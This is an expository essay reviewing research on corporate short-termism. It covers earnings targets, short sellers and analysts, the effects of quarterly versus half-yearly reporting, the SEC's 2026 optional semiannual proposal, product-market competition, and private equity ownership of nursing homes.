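Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea with a scandal that began in September 2003, when American regulators started to investigate several families of mutual funds for illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money and the funds had to sell shares, which pushed down the share prices of companies that had nothing to do with the scandal. Companies with more of their shares held by these funds were more likely to meet or narrowly beat forecasts by cutting research. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' holdings raised the probability of doing so by 16.4 percentage points, a large effect given an average of 11.2%.

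The theory also predicts that very strong firms won't need to send the signal. Consistent with this, research cuts were not associated with beating the forecast by a wide margin. Among firms with large holdings by the suspect funds, those that reached the forecast by cutting research had better share returns when they announced their earnings, and they outperformed comparable firms over the next three years. The later returns don't show that the cuts helped, because healthy firms should do better anyway and a share price that has fallen through forced selling should recover.

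Tong and Zhang (2023), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, found instead that investors in general punish short-termist research cuts. The two results may be compatible, because Aghamolla and colleagues found the favourable reaction at announcement only among firms in which the suspect funds had large holdings. Without a reason like this to think a firm's troubles are temporary, investors may see a research cut only as a loss of research.

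### Do short sellers and analysts cause short-termism?

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The threat of a falling share price could make managers protect this quarter's profit, or it could stop them from wasting money. As a test, the SEC lifted a restriction on short selling for a randomly chosen group of large companies between 2005 and 2007.

He, Ren and Tian (2025), in *Do Short Sellers Affect Corporate Innovation?*, found that the quality and value of innovation improved more at these companies than at others. They suggest that short sellers discipline managers partly by starting lawsuits over patents. *Saving Long-Term Investment from Short-Termism* reports that the threat of short selling increased research spending across nearly 12,000 firms in 33 countries.

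The evidence on analysts is more divided. He and Tian (2013) studied companies that lost analysts when brokerage firms closed or merged, for reasons unrelated to the companies. Those companies later obtained more patents, which suggests that analysts' scrutiny had been holding innovation back. But Almeida and colleagues cite two other studies from the same year in which companies with fewer analysts spent less on research.

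Such disagreements arise partly because researchers must make many choices, such as which years to include and how to measure innovation. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, tested how much these choices matter. They used AI agents, programs that can write and run code, to re-examine 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments, including the short-selling test and the brokerage closures. For each paper, the agents repeated the analysis with every combination of reasonable options for the most important choices, typically 192 versions. A version counted as supporting the paper's claim if the effect had the same direction and was statistically significant at the 10% level.

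On average, only 25% of the versions supported the published claim. For 39 claims based on the short-selling test, the average was 21%. The direction of the effect was more stable, holding in 68% of versions across all the experiments. Average support was 22% for claims about distant effects and 65% for claims about immediate ones, though only eight claims were about immediate effects. Innovation is a distant effect of the short-selling test, because the new rule had to change what short sellers did or threatened to do, and then how managers behaved, before it could change what their firms invented.

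If the rule had no effect on any of these outcomes, about 5% of versions would support a claim by chance. The benchmark should probably be higher, because researchers are more likely to publish a result that was significant in at least one version. The 21% average is therefore weak support for the literature as a whole.

Gao and Xiao stress that a low figure doesn't prove a claim false, since a real effect can become insignificant when an analyst makes a noisier choice. The agents also had to rebuild the data for most papers and analysed each paper only once. An average over 39 claims can't settle whether short selling improved innovation, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these studies. None of the 13 experiments compares firms on either side of an earnings forecast, so Gao and Xiao did not test Terry's results or the buyback studies in the same way.

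## Whether more frequent reporting reduces investment

American managers face a new earnings forecast every quarter partly because the law requires their companies to report quarterly. Reporting less often might give them more freedom to invest for the long run. But investors would also have to wait longer to find out if a manager was wasting their money.

### Slow projects and wasteful ones

Bhojraj and Libby's experiment suggested that quarterly reports can make managers avoid projects that pay off slowly. Suppose a manufacturer buys better machines, and customers take nine months to notice that its products have improved. An annual report would include the first extra sales, whereas the first three quarterly reports would show only the costs. A manager who cared about the share price might therefore not buy the machines.

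Now suppose the manager wants to build an unnecessarily grand headquarters. With quarterly reports, investors would see the effect on profit sooner, and the threat of a lower share price might stop the project.

Frank Gigler and colleagues (2014) extended Stein's theory to show that more frequent reporting can discourage projects with a negative NPV but can also lead investors to judge long projects too early. The SEC cites the model for both conclusions in its 2026 proposal to let companies report every six months. Whether investment improves overall depends on how many long projects and how many negative-NPV projects managers would otherwise choose.

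### Hard and soft information

Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, distinguish hard information, such as earnings, which outsiders can verify, from soft information, such as the quality of a company's culture, which they can't. Publishing earnings gives investors more information in total, but it also gives managers a reason to raise earnings at the expense of what outsiders can't verify.

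A simplified version of their model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all firms are weak and worth $60 million each. The others are strong and worth $100 million, or up to $110 million if their managers invest in the company's culture, which investors can't see. Weak firms always have low earnings. A strong firm that doesn't invest always has high earnings, but investing half the best amount gives it a 12.5% chance of low earnings, and investing the full amount a 50% chance. If managers care equally about the share price and the firm's long-run value, the results are:

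| Chance that a firm's earnings become public | Investment by strong firms, as a share of the best amount | Value of a strong firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | 100% | $110.0 million |
| 50% | 50% | $105.0 million |
| 100% | 24% | $102.4 million |

Managers would also invest fully if investors could verify everything, because the share price would then reflect the investment. Publishing only what can be measured is worse for investment than publishing everything or nothing.

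Publishing earnings still makes it cheaper for a firm to raise money. People who buy new shares know that they may have to sell in a hurry to traders who know more about the firm, so they pay less for the shares. Published earnings narrow this gap in knowledge. But Edmans and colleagues conclude that firms with valuable opportunities for growth should disclose less than others. They give the example of Porsche, which refused to report quarterly because it thought doing so would lead to short-termism. In August 2001 the German stock exchange expelled it from an index of medium-sized companies.

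Most firms would find it hard to follow Porsche's example. Suppose a firm promises not to publish quarterly earnings, so that its manager can invest freely. If the manager invests and earnings are still high, he or she will want to publish them. Investors know this and treat silence as a sign of low earnings. The manager then has the same reason to protect earnings as before, and investment suffers. A legal limit on disclosure could solve this problem, but it would have to be the same for firms with very different needs.

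### How American companies came to report quarterly

The SEC has required annual reports on its standard form since 1935. From 1946 to 1953 it also made some companies publish their sales every quarter. In 1955 it introduced half-yearly reports, which contained little more than sales, tax and profit. In 1970 it replaced them with the quarterly reports that companies still file.

The New York Stock Exchange began pressing its companies to report quarterly in the 1920s, and by the mid-1950s about 90% of its active domestic companies did so. The American Stock Exchange began only in 1962. Some companies therefore had to start reporting more often when others had already been doing so for years.

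Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, used these differences in a difference-in-differences comparison. They identified 545 cases in which a company began reporting more often because of the SEC's rules or pressure from the American Stock Exchange. They matched each case with a company of similar size, in the same broad industry, that already reported quarterly.

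Relative to the matched companies, those that had to report more often reduced their annual spending on fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, by 1.9% of total assets. Companies in the wider sample spent 8.6% of their assets a year on average, so this was a fall of roughly a fifth. The reduction lasted at least five years.

The affected companies had invested more than the matched ones before the change and invested about the same amount afterwards. Quarterly reporting may have held investment back, or the affected companies may have grown quickly at first and then slowed down as they matured. Kraft and colleagues adjusted for companies' age and accumulated profits, which hardly changed the estimate. They also found that investment in the two groups had moved in parallel in the two years before the change. Slowing growth could explain the result only if it had coincided with the change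 on three separate occasions, around 1955, 1962 and 1970.

A manager may avoid a slow project for fear that several poor quarters will convince investors it has failed. This could explain why companies cut spending on machines even though cancelling a machine adds little to this year's profit. The study can't show whether companies cut research too, because research figures were missing for over 80% of the observations.

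### Short-termism or better discipline

Kraft and colleagues found that the affected companies performed worse after the change, which suggests that the lost projects were not wasteful. Cutting wasteful projects would have let the companies produce about as much as before with fewer assets. In the third to fifth years after the change, their annual profit fell by 1.4% of assets relative to the matched companies, and their sales growth fell by 5.8 percentage points. Sales per dollar of assets also fell, by about 12 cents, though this estimate was less certain.

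These results are evidence against better discipline as the main explanation. They are weaker evidence for short-termism, because a decline in business prospects would also reduce investment, growth and profit.

A second, more specific test compares industries. If quarterly reports make managers avoid slow projects, investment should fall most in industries where equipment takes a long time to pay for itself. It fell by about 3% of assets in these industries, with no clear change in the others. Companies also did not reduce their cash or inventories, which bring benefits sooner.

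However, the measure of how quickly investment pays off was rough. Kraft and colleagues estimated the share of six years' returns that arrives in the first year, and their estimates averaged 26% with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. A true share has to lie between 0 and 100%, and shares with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 44 points, so some of the estimates must have fallen outside the possible range. These errors matter less because the test only sorted industries into a faster half and a slower half, but some industries were probably in the wrong half.

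Renhui Fu and colleagues (2020) studied the same period and found that more frequent reporting reduced companies' innovation output, which researchers usually measure with patents. This suggests that the harm went beyond investment in buildings and machines. But it isn't independent confirmation, because both studies rely on the same rule changes and could share the same undetected flaws.

More frequent reporting also had benefits. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) found that it reduced the return shareholders demanded and narrowed the gap between better- and worse-informed investors, even when it was compulsory. Cheaper capital should have encouraged companies to invest more. If investment fell anyway, the pressure on managers must have outweighed this benefit, as can happen in Edmans, Heinle and Huang's model. However, Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007) found no clear evidence that compulsory quarterly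 reports made share prices reflect earnings any sooner.

### Europe and Singapore

The evidence from more recent changes in other countries is different. A 2004 European Union directive required listed companies to publish short statements between their half-yearly reports. The UK began requiring these quarterly statements in 2007 and stopped in 2014, a year after the EU dropped its requirement.

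Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that European companies engaged in more real earnings management, such as overproduction and cuts in discretionary spending, after they had to report quarterly. But Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no fall in investment when the UK introduced quarterly statements.

Both findings could be correct. A company that postpones a training course or a purchase of laboratory equipment to reach a quarterly target may still invest as much as before over several years. Kraft and colleagues consider such delays potentially less costly than abandoning long projects.

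Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) studied Singapore, which required quarterly reporting only from companies above a size threshold. Using regression discontinuity, they found that the requirement lowered the value of smaller companies and brought no clear improvement in information, but they found no sign of short-termist investment. The cost of preparing the reports could explain the loss of value, especially at small companies.

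### Why the results differ

The UK's quarterly statements contained much less than American quarterly reports. Companies had to describe important events and their general financial position but didn't have to publish profit figures. Nallareddy and colleagues found that 94% of the companies affected by the requirement gave no quarterly figures for sales and earnings, so their investors had no new profit figure to react to and their managers had no new target to reach. Although the UK result is good evidence about brief written updates, it is therefore weak evidence about quarterly accounts.

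For the same reason, we can't infer much from what happened when the UK dropped its requirement. Companies can also keep reporting voluntarily. A study by Tobias Bornemann and colleagues, cited by the SEC, found that when Austria stopped requiring quarterly reports from companies in its main market segment, only a few gave them up entirely. Most left out only the explanatory notes. If investors still receive profit figures every quarter, a change in the law may have little effect on managers.

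The studies also use different comparison groups. Kraft and colleagues compared American companies with other American companies, which faced the same economy and most of the same laws. According to Edmans and colleagues, an early version of Ernstberger's study compared European countries with quarterly reporting to those with half-yearly reporting. Other differences between those countries could have affected the result. The Singapore study avoids this problem, but its comparison applies only to companies close to the threshold, which may respond differently from large ones.

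The American studies examine the most relevant kind of report, but their data come from the least relevant period. Kraft and colleagues argue that managers and investors may have become more concerned with short-term share prices since 1970, in which case quarterly reporting would do more harm now. But investors also have far more information than they did then, so a single quarterly figure may matter less than it used to. Some use satellite images to follow retailers' business between reports. The SEC describes the evidence on how reporting frequency affects companies' real decisions as "mixed".

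### The proposal to make quarterly reports optional

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports, while still filing an annual report. Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* explains that companies would choose once a year by ticking a box and couldn't change that choice during the year. A company that left the box empty would continue to report quarterly.

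The SEC estimates that almost 6,000 companies could use the option, and that each one using it would save about $198,000 a year in direct costs. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey of 183 listed companies, 75% thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reporting.

Investors' representatives have been less enthusiastic. In July, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute had objected that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for financial advisers and their clients. The SEC received so many comments that it was still working through them after the 6 July deadline.

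The rule was still a proposal on 23 November, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm said final versions of some pending SEC rules were expected in early 2027, but didn't say whether this rule was one of them.

### What the studies predict for an optional rule

If Kraft and colleagues' estimate applied to a company with $1 billion of assets today, more frequent reporting would reduce its investment by about $19 million a year, almost a hundred times the direct saving the SEC expects. But the estimate combines companies that moved from annual to half-yearly reports with those that moved to quarterly ones, so it doesn't show how much investment would return if a company went from four reports a year to two. It also comes from companies that had to report more often, and the effect may not reverse when companies that have reported quarterly for decades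 are allowed to report less often.

Managers may also continue to publish quarterly earnings. The proposal makes no general change to the rules on earnings releases or to companies' practice of giving investors guidance (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Companies issue these releases separately from the reports they file with the SEC, and often before them. In the SEC's data, larger companies issued an earnings release with about 92% of their quarterly and annual reports, and smaller companies with 56%. If the releases continue, analysts can still publish quarterly forecasts and managers will still have quarterly targets to meet.

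Edmans, Heinle and Huang's model gives a reason to expect this. A company that chose half-yearly reports could still announce a good first quarter, so investors might suspect that a silent company had a bad one. In the model, letting companies choose to disclose less doesn't solve the problem, but legally limiting disclosure does.

Some companies also have practical reasons to keep reporting quarterly. Many loan agreements require quarterly figures. A company selling new shares or bonds may also need recent accounts reviewed by an outside accountant, because the banks managing the sale often ask for the accountant's assurance about them. The SEC doesn't estimate how many companies would switch to half-yearly reports, but it suggests they might suit young biotechnology companies, whose investors care more about clinical trials than about quarterly profit. A single quarter's earnings should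 have little effect on these companies' share prices, so fewer reports would save them money but do little to make their managers plan further ahead.

The SEC itself doubts that the change would much affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years. Three extra months between reports are a small part of such a project's life, and executives' pay or the earnings guidance they give investors may matter more.

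An optional rule would also be harder to study than the compulsory changes of 1955 and 1970, because the companies that chose half-yearly reports might already differ from the others. If companies with the best long-term projects were the most likely to choose half-yearly reports, they would probably invest more than other companies even if the reports had no effect. Half-yearly reporting could instead look harmful if companies with bad news to hide were the most likely to choose it.

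## Whether product-market competition shortens or lengthens firms' horizons

Customers, like investors, put pressure on managers. They can leave a firm that lets its products or service get worse, and leaving is easier when the firm has many rivals. Competition should therefore encourage firms to look after their customers. But it also lowers the profit a firm can expect from those customers in later years, so the firm has less to gain by being patient.

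Suppose a food manufacturer can save $5 million this year by using worse ingredients. If its customers notice, some of them will leave for good. At a 10% discount rate, losing $1 million of profit every year is equivalent to losing $10 million today. With invented but plausible numbers, the cost might vary with competition as follows:

| Competition | Yearly profit | Share of profit lost if customers notice | Cost to the firm today |
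|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $10 million | 4% | $4 million |
| Moderate | $6 million | 15% | $9 million |
| Fierce | $1 million | 40% | $4 million |

The firm has a reason to keep the good ingredients only under moderate competition. When competition is weak, few customers have a better alternative, and when it is fierce, many leave, but the firm earned so little from them that losing them costs only $4 million. Even under moderate competition, if customers had only a 50% chance of noticing the change, the expected cost would fall to $4.5 million and the firm would make more money by using worse ingredients.

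Using worse ingredients isn't short-termist if it saves the firm more than it costs in the long run, because it then makes the firm more valuable, however badly it treats customers. It would be short-termist if a manager did it to reach an earnings target when the firm was sure to lose $9 million later. Most studies of competition measure misconduct, quality or types of spending, and these measures don't always distinguish the two cases.

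### Why firms may copy conduct they dislike

Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) explains how bad conduct can spread even if nobody becomes greedier. He assumes that owners will give up some income to behave well, but less as they get poorer. If one shoemaker cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices. Its rivals then earn less, and some decide they can no longer afford to employ only adults.

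Shleifer applied the same reasoning to earnings manipulation during the technology boom of the late 1990s. Firms were competing for investors' money as well as for customers. A firm that exaggerated its earnings could raise money more cheaply, attract staff with share options and use its expensive shares to buy other companies. Many young firms, including Amazon, issued shares to fund their ongoing operations, so a low share price could threaten their survival. An established firm with a low share price might be taken over by a rival with a higher one.

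Investors should eventually notice the exaggeration and charge such firms more for capital. Shleifer doubted this would happen in time to save the honest firms. He also thought public criticism works best on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, whose brand lets it charge more than its rivals.

Shleifer's paper offers examples and an argument but no statistical test, and it is about ethics rather than the value of firms. He also expected competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and wealthier societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour.

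### American manufacturers after China joined the WTO

Fromenteau, Schymik and Tscheke (2019), in *Foreign Competition and the Durability of US Firm Investments*, used China's 2001 entry into the World Trade Organization to test whether firms choose shorter-lived investments when they expect tougher competition. Before then, Congress had to approve the normal, low tariffs on Chinese goods every year, and American manufacturers could hope that it would one day refuse. China's entry ended that hope, and Fromenteau and colleagues argue that this mattered most in industries that high tariffs had traditionally protected.

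They studied 4,428 listed American manufacturers and sorted their spending into seven classes. They ranked these by depreciation rate, the share of its value that an asset loses each year:

| Type of spending | Depreciation rate |
|---|---|
| Advertising | 60% |
| Computers | 30% |
| Research and development | 20% |
| Transport equipment | 16% |
| Machinery | 12% |
| Buildings | 3% |
| Land | 0% |

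The study compares different kinds of spending within the same firm in the same year. If a toy maker halves all its investment because demand has fallen, the mix stays the same, so the cut doesn't affect the comparison. If it cuts spending on buildings by 30% and on computers by only 10%, the mix shifts towards short-lived assets. Fromenteau and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison to check whether the mix shifted more in industries that high tariffs had protected. This method removes the effect of anything that changes all of a firm's investments by the same proportion, such as a recession or a new chief executive who dislikes spending.

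They found that firms did shift toward shorter-lived investments. Chinese competition in the firms' industries rose by 57.4% on average between 1999 and 2003. They estimate that this raised advertising spending by about 17.2% relative to spending on land. For example, if a firm's spending on land fell from $10 million to $8 million, its advertising spending would fall from $10 million to only about $9.4 million. If spending on land didn't change, the average life of a firm's investments would fall by 66 days. Firms would have to replace their assets slightly sooner, which would cost about $5.42 in extra interest for every $1,000 invested.

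The effect on the average life of investments is small, and the estimate behind these figures is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger when the seven classes are ranked from 1 to 7. The timing also fits, because the shift appears between 2000 and 2001. Part of the shift reflects an unusual dip in 2000 in a few industries, including cigarettes and dairy products, where changes in regulation may have encouraged longer-lived investment that year. The main result holds without those industries.

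Research is hard to place in this ranking because its accounting rate of 20% puts it among the shorter-lived investments, but a new drug can take more than a decade to earn anything. If Chinese competition made firms do more research, long-term investment could look like short-termism. In their 2017 draft, Fromenteau and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without research and got almost the same estimate. When they treated research as the longest-lived investment, the estimate was smaller and significant only at the 10% level.

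### Lower returns or less patience

In Fromenteau and colleagues' model, firms choose shorter-lived assets because competition has made longer-lived ones less valuable. The researchers present this effect as a cause of corporate short-termism, but the firms are maximizing profit.

Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a machine that brings in $2 million a year for ten years, or on computers that bring in $6 million a year for two years. At a 10% discount rate, the machine's net present value (NPV) is about $2.3 million and the computers' is $0.4 million, so the machine is the better choice. Now suppose the firm learns that Chinese rivals will enter the market in two years and reduce the machine's later returns to $1.2 million a year. The machine's NPV falls to minus $1.2 million while the computers' is unchanged, so a manager who buys the computers is doing what a patient owner would want.

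To show short-termism, a study would have to find firms rejecting long-lived projects that were still worth doing despite the new competition. Fromenteau and colleagues had no data on the returns to individual projects. They found that the shift was clearest among the less productive firms in each industry, with no clear shift among the most productive fifth. This is consistent with firms responding correctly, because less productive firms had the most to fear from cheaper imports. It doesn't rule out short-termism, though, since managers of struggling firms may also be the most anxious about this year's results. The study provides good evidence that competition can shorten the life of what firms buy, but little evidence about whether managers became less patient.

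Firms may also respond to a new rival by investing more. Bao and Chen (2018), in *Foreign Rivals Are Coming to Town*, used news from over 35,000 media outlets to identify when domestic firms faced possible investment by a foreign multinational. The threatened firms raised their productivity and innovated more. A firm has a reason to improve its product if doing so can keep it ahead of a rival, even if competition lowers the return on its existing machines.

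### Emissions tests that drivers want to pass

In New York State, private garages test cars for illegal pollution. A garage that fails a car may lose the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages to see whether competition made garages more tempted to pass cars that should fail.

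Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, added to this effect, but by less than the one before. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages facing competition, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition.

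Using a change in New York's car testing, Bennett and colleagues found that competition between garages increased leniency more for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. From 2004, cars built in 1996 or later were tested through their onboard computers. Older cars still had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can manipulate by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. If cars in areas with many garages passed more often simply because they were cleaner, there would be no obvious reason for this difference.

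A lenient garage isn't necessarily short-termist. Because the state fixed the price of a test, garages couldn't compete on price, but they could win customers' loyalty by making the test easier to pass. Passing a dirty car brings in only a small fee today, and the profit comes from years of repairs. A patient owner who thinks the risk of punishment is low may therefore have more reason to cheat than an impatient one. Competition helped drivers pass but harmed the public by keeping polluting cars on the road.

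Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found similar evidence in Chile. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, they report that false results in vehicle inspections appeared as soon as inspectors had to compete. Giving each local market to a single inspector reduced approval rates and emissions without making the service worse. Companies still had to compete for the right to run each market, but drivers could no longer go elsewhere for an easier test.

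### Violations at firms with active rivals

The results look different for misconduct that customers or employees dislike. In *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues studied 8,427 American firms from 2000 to 2018 (64,173 firm-year observations). They measured the competitive threat to a firm by how closely the product description in its annual report resembled the changes its rivals were making to theirs. They measured misconduct using a database of penalties imposed by federal agencies and the Justice Department.

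Firms under greater threat were less likely to commit violations and paid lower penalties. Chen and colleagues explain this by the consequences of violations. Violations against consumers, employees and the environment were all associated with slower sales growth, and the link was stronger in competitive markets. Firms that had mistreated employees also had lower productivity and higher staff turnover. In competitive markets, rivals have a reason to publicise a firm's misconduct, and customers and employees who object to it can go elsewhere.

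Chen and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences test based on tariff cuts, but they remain cautious about claiming that competition causes better conduct. One reason for caution is that the database includes only violations that the authorities discovered. Only 1,318 of the firms had any on record, and the researchers count the rest as having none. If regulators watch some kinds of firm more closely than others, the comparison could be misleading. The researchers also left out financial firms, so we can't conclude from the study whether stronger competition would have prevented anything like the false accounts at Wells Fargo.

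Caroline Flammer (2015) found that firms facing more foreign competition did more for social responsibility, apparently to attract customers. Such spending may take years to pay off, so it could indicate a longer horizon. But Chen and colleagues found no link between competition and better treatment of stakeholders, such as employees and customers. In their data, competition seems to deter conduct that would drive people away, but not to make firms more generous in other respects.

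### Rivals and earnings targets

Studies of earnings management bear more directly on short-termism, but they disagree. In *Import Competition and Earnings Management*, Lie and Yang (2023) found that firms facing more import competition did less accrual manipulation and less real earnings management. Lie and Yang compare this effect to that of good corporate governance.

By contrast, Barber and Hollie (2020), in *Competition's impact on research and development real activities earnings management*, found that firms under strong competitive pressure were more likely to use unusually low research spending to meet an earnings target. The firm-level study *Product market competition and earnings management* found more misreporting in the accounts under competition but less manipulation of real activities. One explanation is that a firm with strong rivals can't risk damaging its business by cutting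 research or training, so its managers change the accounts instead.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure competition. Lie and Yang argue that several measures in earlier studies are flawed and give misleading results. Market concentration, the share of sales held by the largest firms, can rise even when competition increases. Suppose five American firms each make a fifth of an industry's domestic output, and cheap imports drive two of them out of business. The three largest firms' share of domestic output rises from 60% to 100%. A researcher who looked only at domestic output would wrongly conclude that competition had weakened.

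Measures of competition based on what managers write have a different problem. A manager whose firm is doing badly may both manipulate its earnings and blame competition for its results. The firms that mention competition most would then manipulate their earnings most, even if competition did not cause the manipulation. The firm-level study acknowledges this possibility.

Lie and Yang avoid both problems by using changes in import competition that the firms didn't cause. This makes their result more convincing than a simple correlation, though it may not apply to competition between domestic firms. Barber and Hollie provide the most direct evidence of the harm that critics of short-termism fear, because they study research and earnings targets. But their measure of competition tracks changes in rivals' products, and a firm whose rivals have just overtaken it may have good reasons to abandon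 some of its research.

### Two kinds of competition between English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities and some family doctors. These buyers could compare prices and waiting times but had much less information about how well hospitals treated patients. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that heart-attack patients died at higher rates where hospitals faced more competition.

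A hospital might have spent £1 million on treating 200 more people from its waiting list or on hiring more nurses for its heart unit. Both could be worthwhile, but only shorter waiting times would help it win contracts. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks, except that the reward came from competition instead of a commission.

In 2006 the government introduced a different system, in which patients could choose where to have planned treatment, the price was the same at every hospital, and more information about quality was available. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that this time competition lowered death rates. Since hospitals could no longer attract patients with lower prices, they had more reason to compete on quality.

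The contrast is informative because both studies cover the same health service and look at deaths after heart attacks. But prices, information and who chose the hospital all changed between the two periods, so we can't tell from these studies alone which change mattered most. Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, since an ambulance usually takes them to a nearby one, so their death rate is useful mainly as a sign of how well a hospital is run overall. The better results after 2006 therefore depend on hospitals having improved care beyond the planned treatments they were competing to provide.

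### Whether buyers can see what is being cut

Fixed prices can't fully explain why English hospitals improved. New York also fixed the price of an emissions test, and competition there made testing worse. Firms competed on quality in both cases, but patients wanted good treatment, while many drivers wanted a lenient test. Competition protects quality only if buyers can see it and are the ones who suffer when it gets worse.

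Evidence from other markets fits this condition fairly well. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers kept more stock when they faced more competition. A shopper notices an empty shelf at once and can go to another shop. They also cite research finding that credit ratings, which grade how risky bonds are, rose when a third major agency entered the market. Bond issuers choose and pay the agency and want high ratings, while the investors who rely on those ratings have no say in the choice. However, other studies found that factories and some retailers kept less stock when competition was stronger.

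How soon customers notice a cut in quality also matters. Passengers find out on their next flight if an airline has stopped serving meals, but if it trains its mechanics less thoroughly, they may see no difference for years, and by then they may not know why its flights are late. A manager who expects to leave in three years has little to fear from cutting training if customers won't notice for five.

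Research is among the hardest investments for customers to protect, because a company that cancels a research programme goes on selling the same products at the same quality. Its customers have no reason to leave until a rival brings out something better. That may happen soon enough to worry the manager who made the cut if the industry's products change every year, but it could take a decade in the drug industry.

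## Private equity owners and the quality of nursing homes and hospitals

Many people enter a nursing home straight after a hospital stay. They can't easily judge its care beforehand, they may be too ill to complain or move, and the government usually pays most of the bill. An owner who lowers the quality of care may therefore lose few customers.

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of debt, and plan to sell them within a few years, so they have an unusually strong reason to raise cash flow quickly. If such pressure harms quality that customers can't see, the harm should show up in the nursing homes and hospitals that these funds buy. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised patients' death rate by 11%. But other researchers found that private equity owners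 sometimes spent more on nursing than was spent before.

### How a buyout makes money

Suppose a fund buys a chain of nursing homes for $100 million. It puts in $25 million from its investors, and the chain itself borrows the other $75 million. If the fund sells the chain for $120 million five years later, $45 million is left after repaying the debt, a gain of 80% on the $25 million. A buyer who had used no debt would have gained only 20%. But if the chain sells for $80 million, the fund gets back $5 million. Meanwhile, the chain has to pay the interest out of its own earnings.

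The fund's managers typically receive 20% of the profit, or $4 million of the $20 million gain, and don't have to pay a matching share of a loss. Most funds have to return their investors' money within ten years, so they usually keep a company for three to seven years.

A fund can also take money out before the sale. It may charge the company "monitoring fees", or sell the company's buildings, pass the cash to investors and leave the company to rent the buildings back. Gupta and colleagues give the example of HCR ManorCare, a large nursing home chain that the Carlyle Group bought in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later, Carlyle sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion. ManorCare then had to rent the property back, couldn't keep up with its rent and interest payments, and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

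A fund that plans to resell a nursing home has a reason to cut care. A home with 105 patients saves about $77,000 a year by spending $2 less per patient each day on nursing. If the next buyer pays eight times the yearly profit and doesn't notice that care has got worse, the home sells for about $613,000 more. This is Stein's problem of hidden investment, except that the owner plans to sell the whole company instead of a few shares.

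Private equity ownership could also improve care. A fund controls the company and sees far more of its operations than ordinary shareholders do, so it has less need to judge managers by quarterly profit. Other researchers have found that private equity owners improved management, workplace safety and food safety in restaurants. But unlike many nursing home residents and hospital patients, diners can easily go elsewhere, and they pay the bill themselves.

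The average American nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from Medicare, the government programme that insures people over 65, and Medicaid, the government programme for people with low incomes. Medicare pays roughly $515 a day per patient and Medicaid $209, while caring for one more patient costs about $160 a day. The rates don't depend on the quality of care. A home can therefore increase its profit by attracting more Medicare patients or spending less on nurses, who account for about half its operating costs.

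### Deaths after short stays

Gupta and colleagues studied 4.2 million Medicare patients who went to a for-profit nursing home for a short stay, usually to recover after hospital treatment. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of these homes between 2004 and 2015. About one patient in six died during the stay or in the 90 days afterwards.

After the buyouts, the homes began admitting healthier patients. Fewer had dementia or needed help with everyday tasks. A simple comparison of death rates before and after the buyouts could therefore hide a decline in care.

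To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients' own homes and the nursing homes. Half the patients went to a nursing home less than five miles away, and a third chose the nearest one. Someone who lives two miles from a fund's nursing home and five miles from any other is more likely to go to the fund's home than someone who lives five miles from it and two miles from another, for reasons unrelated to their health. Among patients who lived relatively close to a fund's home, 24% went to one, compared with 4% of the others. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and illness.

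Suppose 18.4% of the first group died and 18.0% of the second. For every 100 patients, the first group had 0.4 more deaths and 20 more people in funds' homes. If distance affected survival only through the choice of home, those 20 people must account for the extra deaths, so their risk of dying was 2 percentage points higher (0.4 divided by 20). The full calculation, which also compares each home before and after its buyout, gives about the same answer:

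| Outcome | Simple comparison | Comparison using distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2% higher | 11% higher |
| Patients losing mobility | 6.2% higher | 3% higher |
| Patients developing pressure ulcers | 8.5% higher | No change |
| Patients in increasing pain | 10.5% higher | 8.3% higher |
| Amount billed for the stay | Slightly lower | 8% higher |

The gap between the two estimates for deaths is uncomfortably large. The simple comparison already adjusts for age, sex and 17 kinds of disease, so if it missed an 11% rise, the new patients must have been healthier in ways not captured by those records. Alternatively, the effect may be larger for people who go to the nearest home, perhaps because they are less able to look for a better one. Gupta and colleagues estimated that the average patient would face a similar increase, but that estimate depends on further assumptions about how the effect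 varies between patients.

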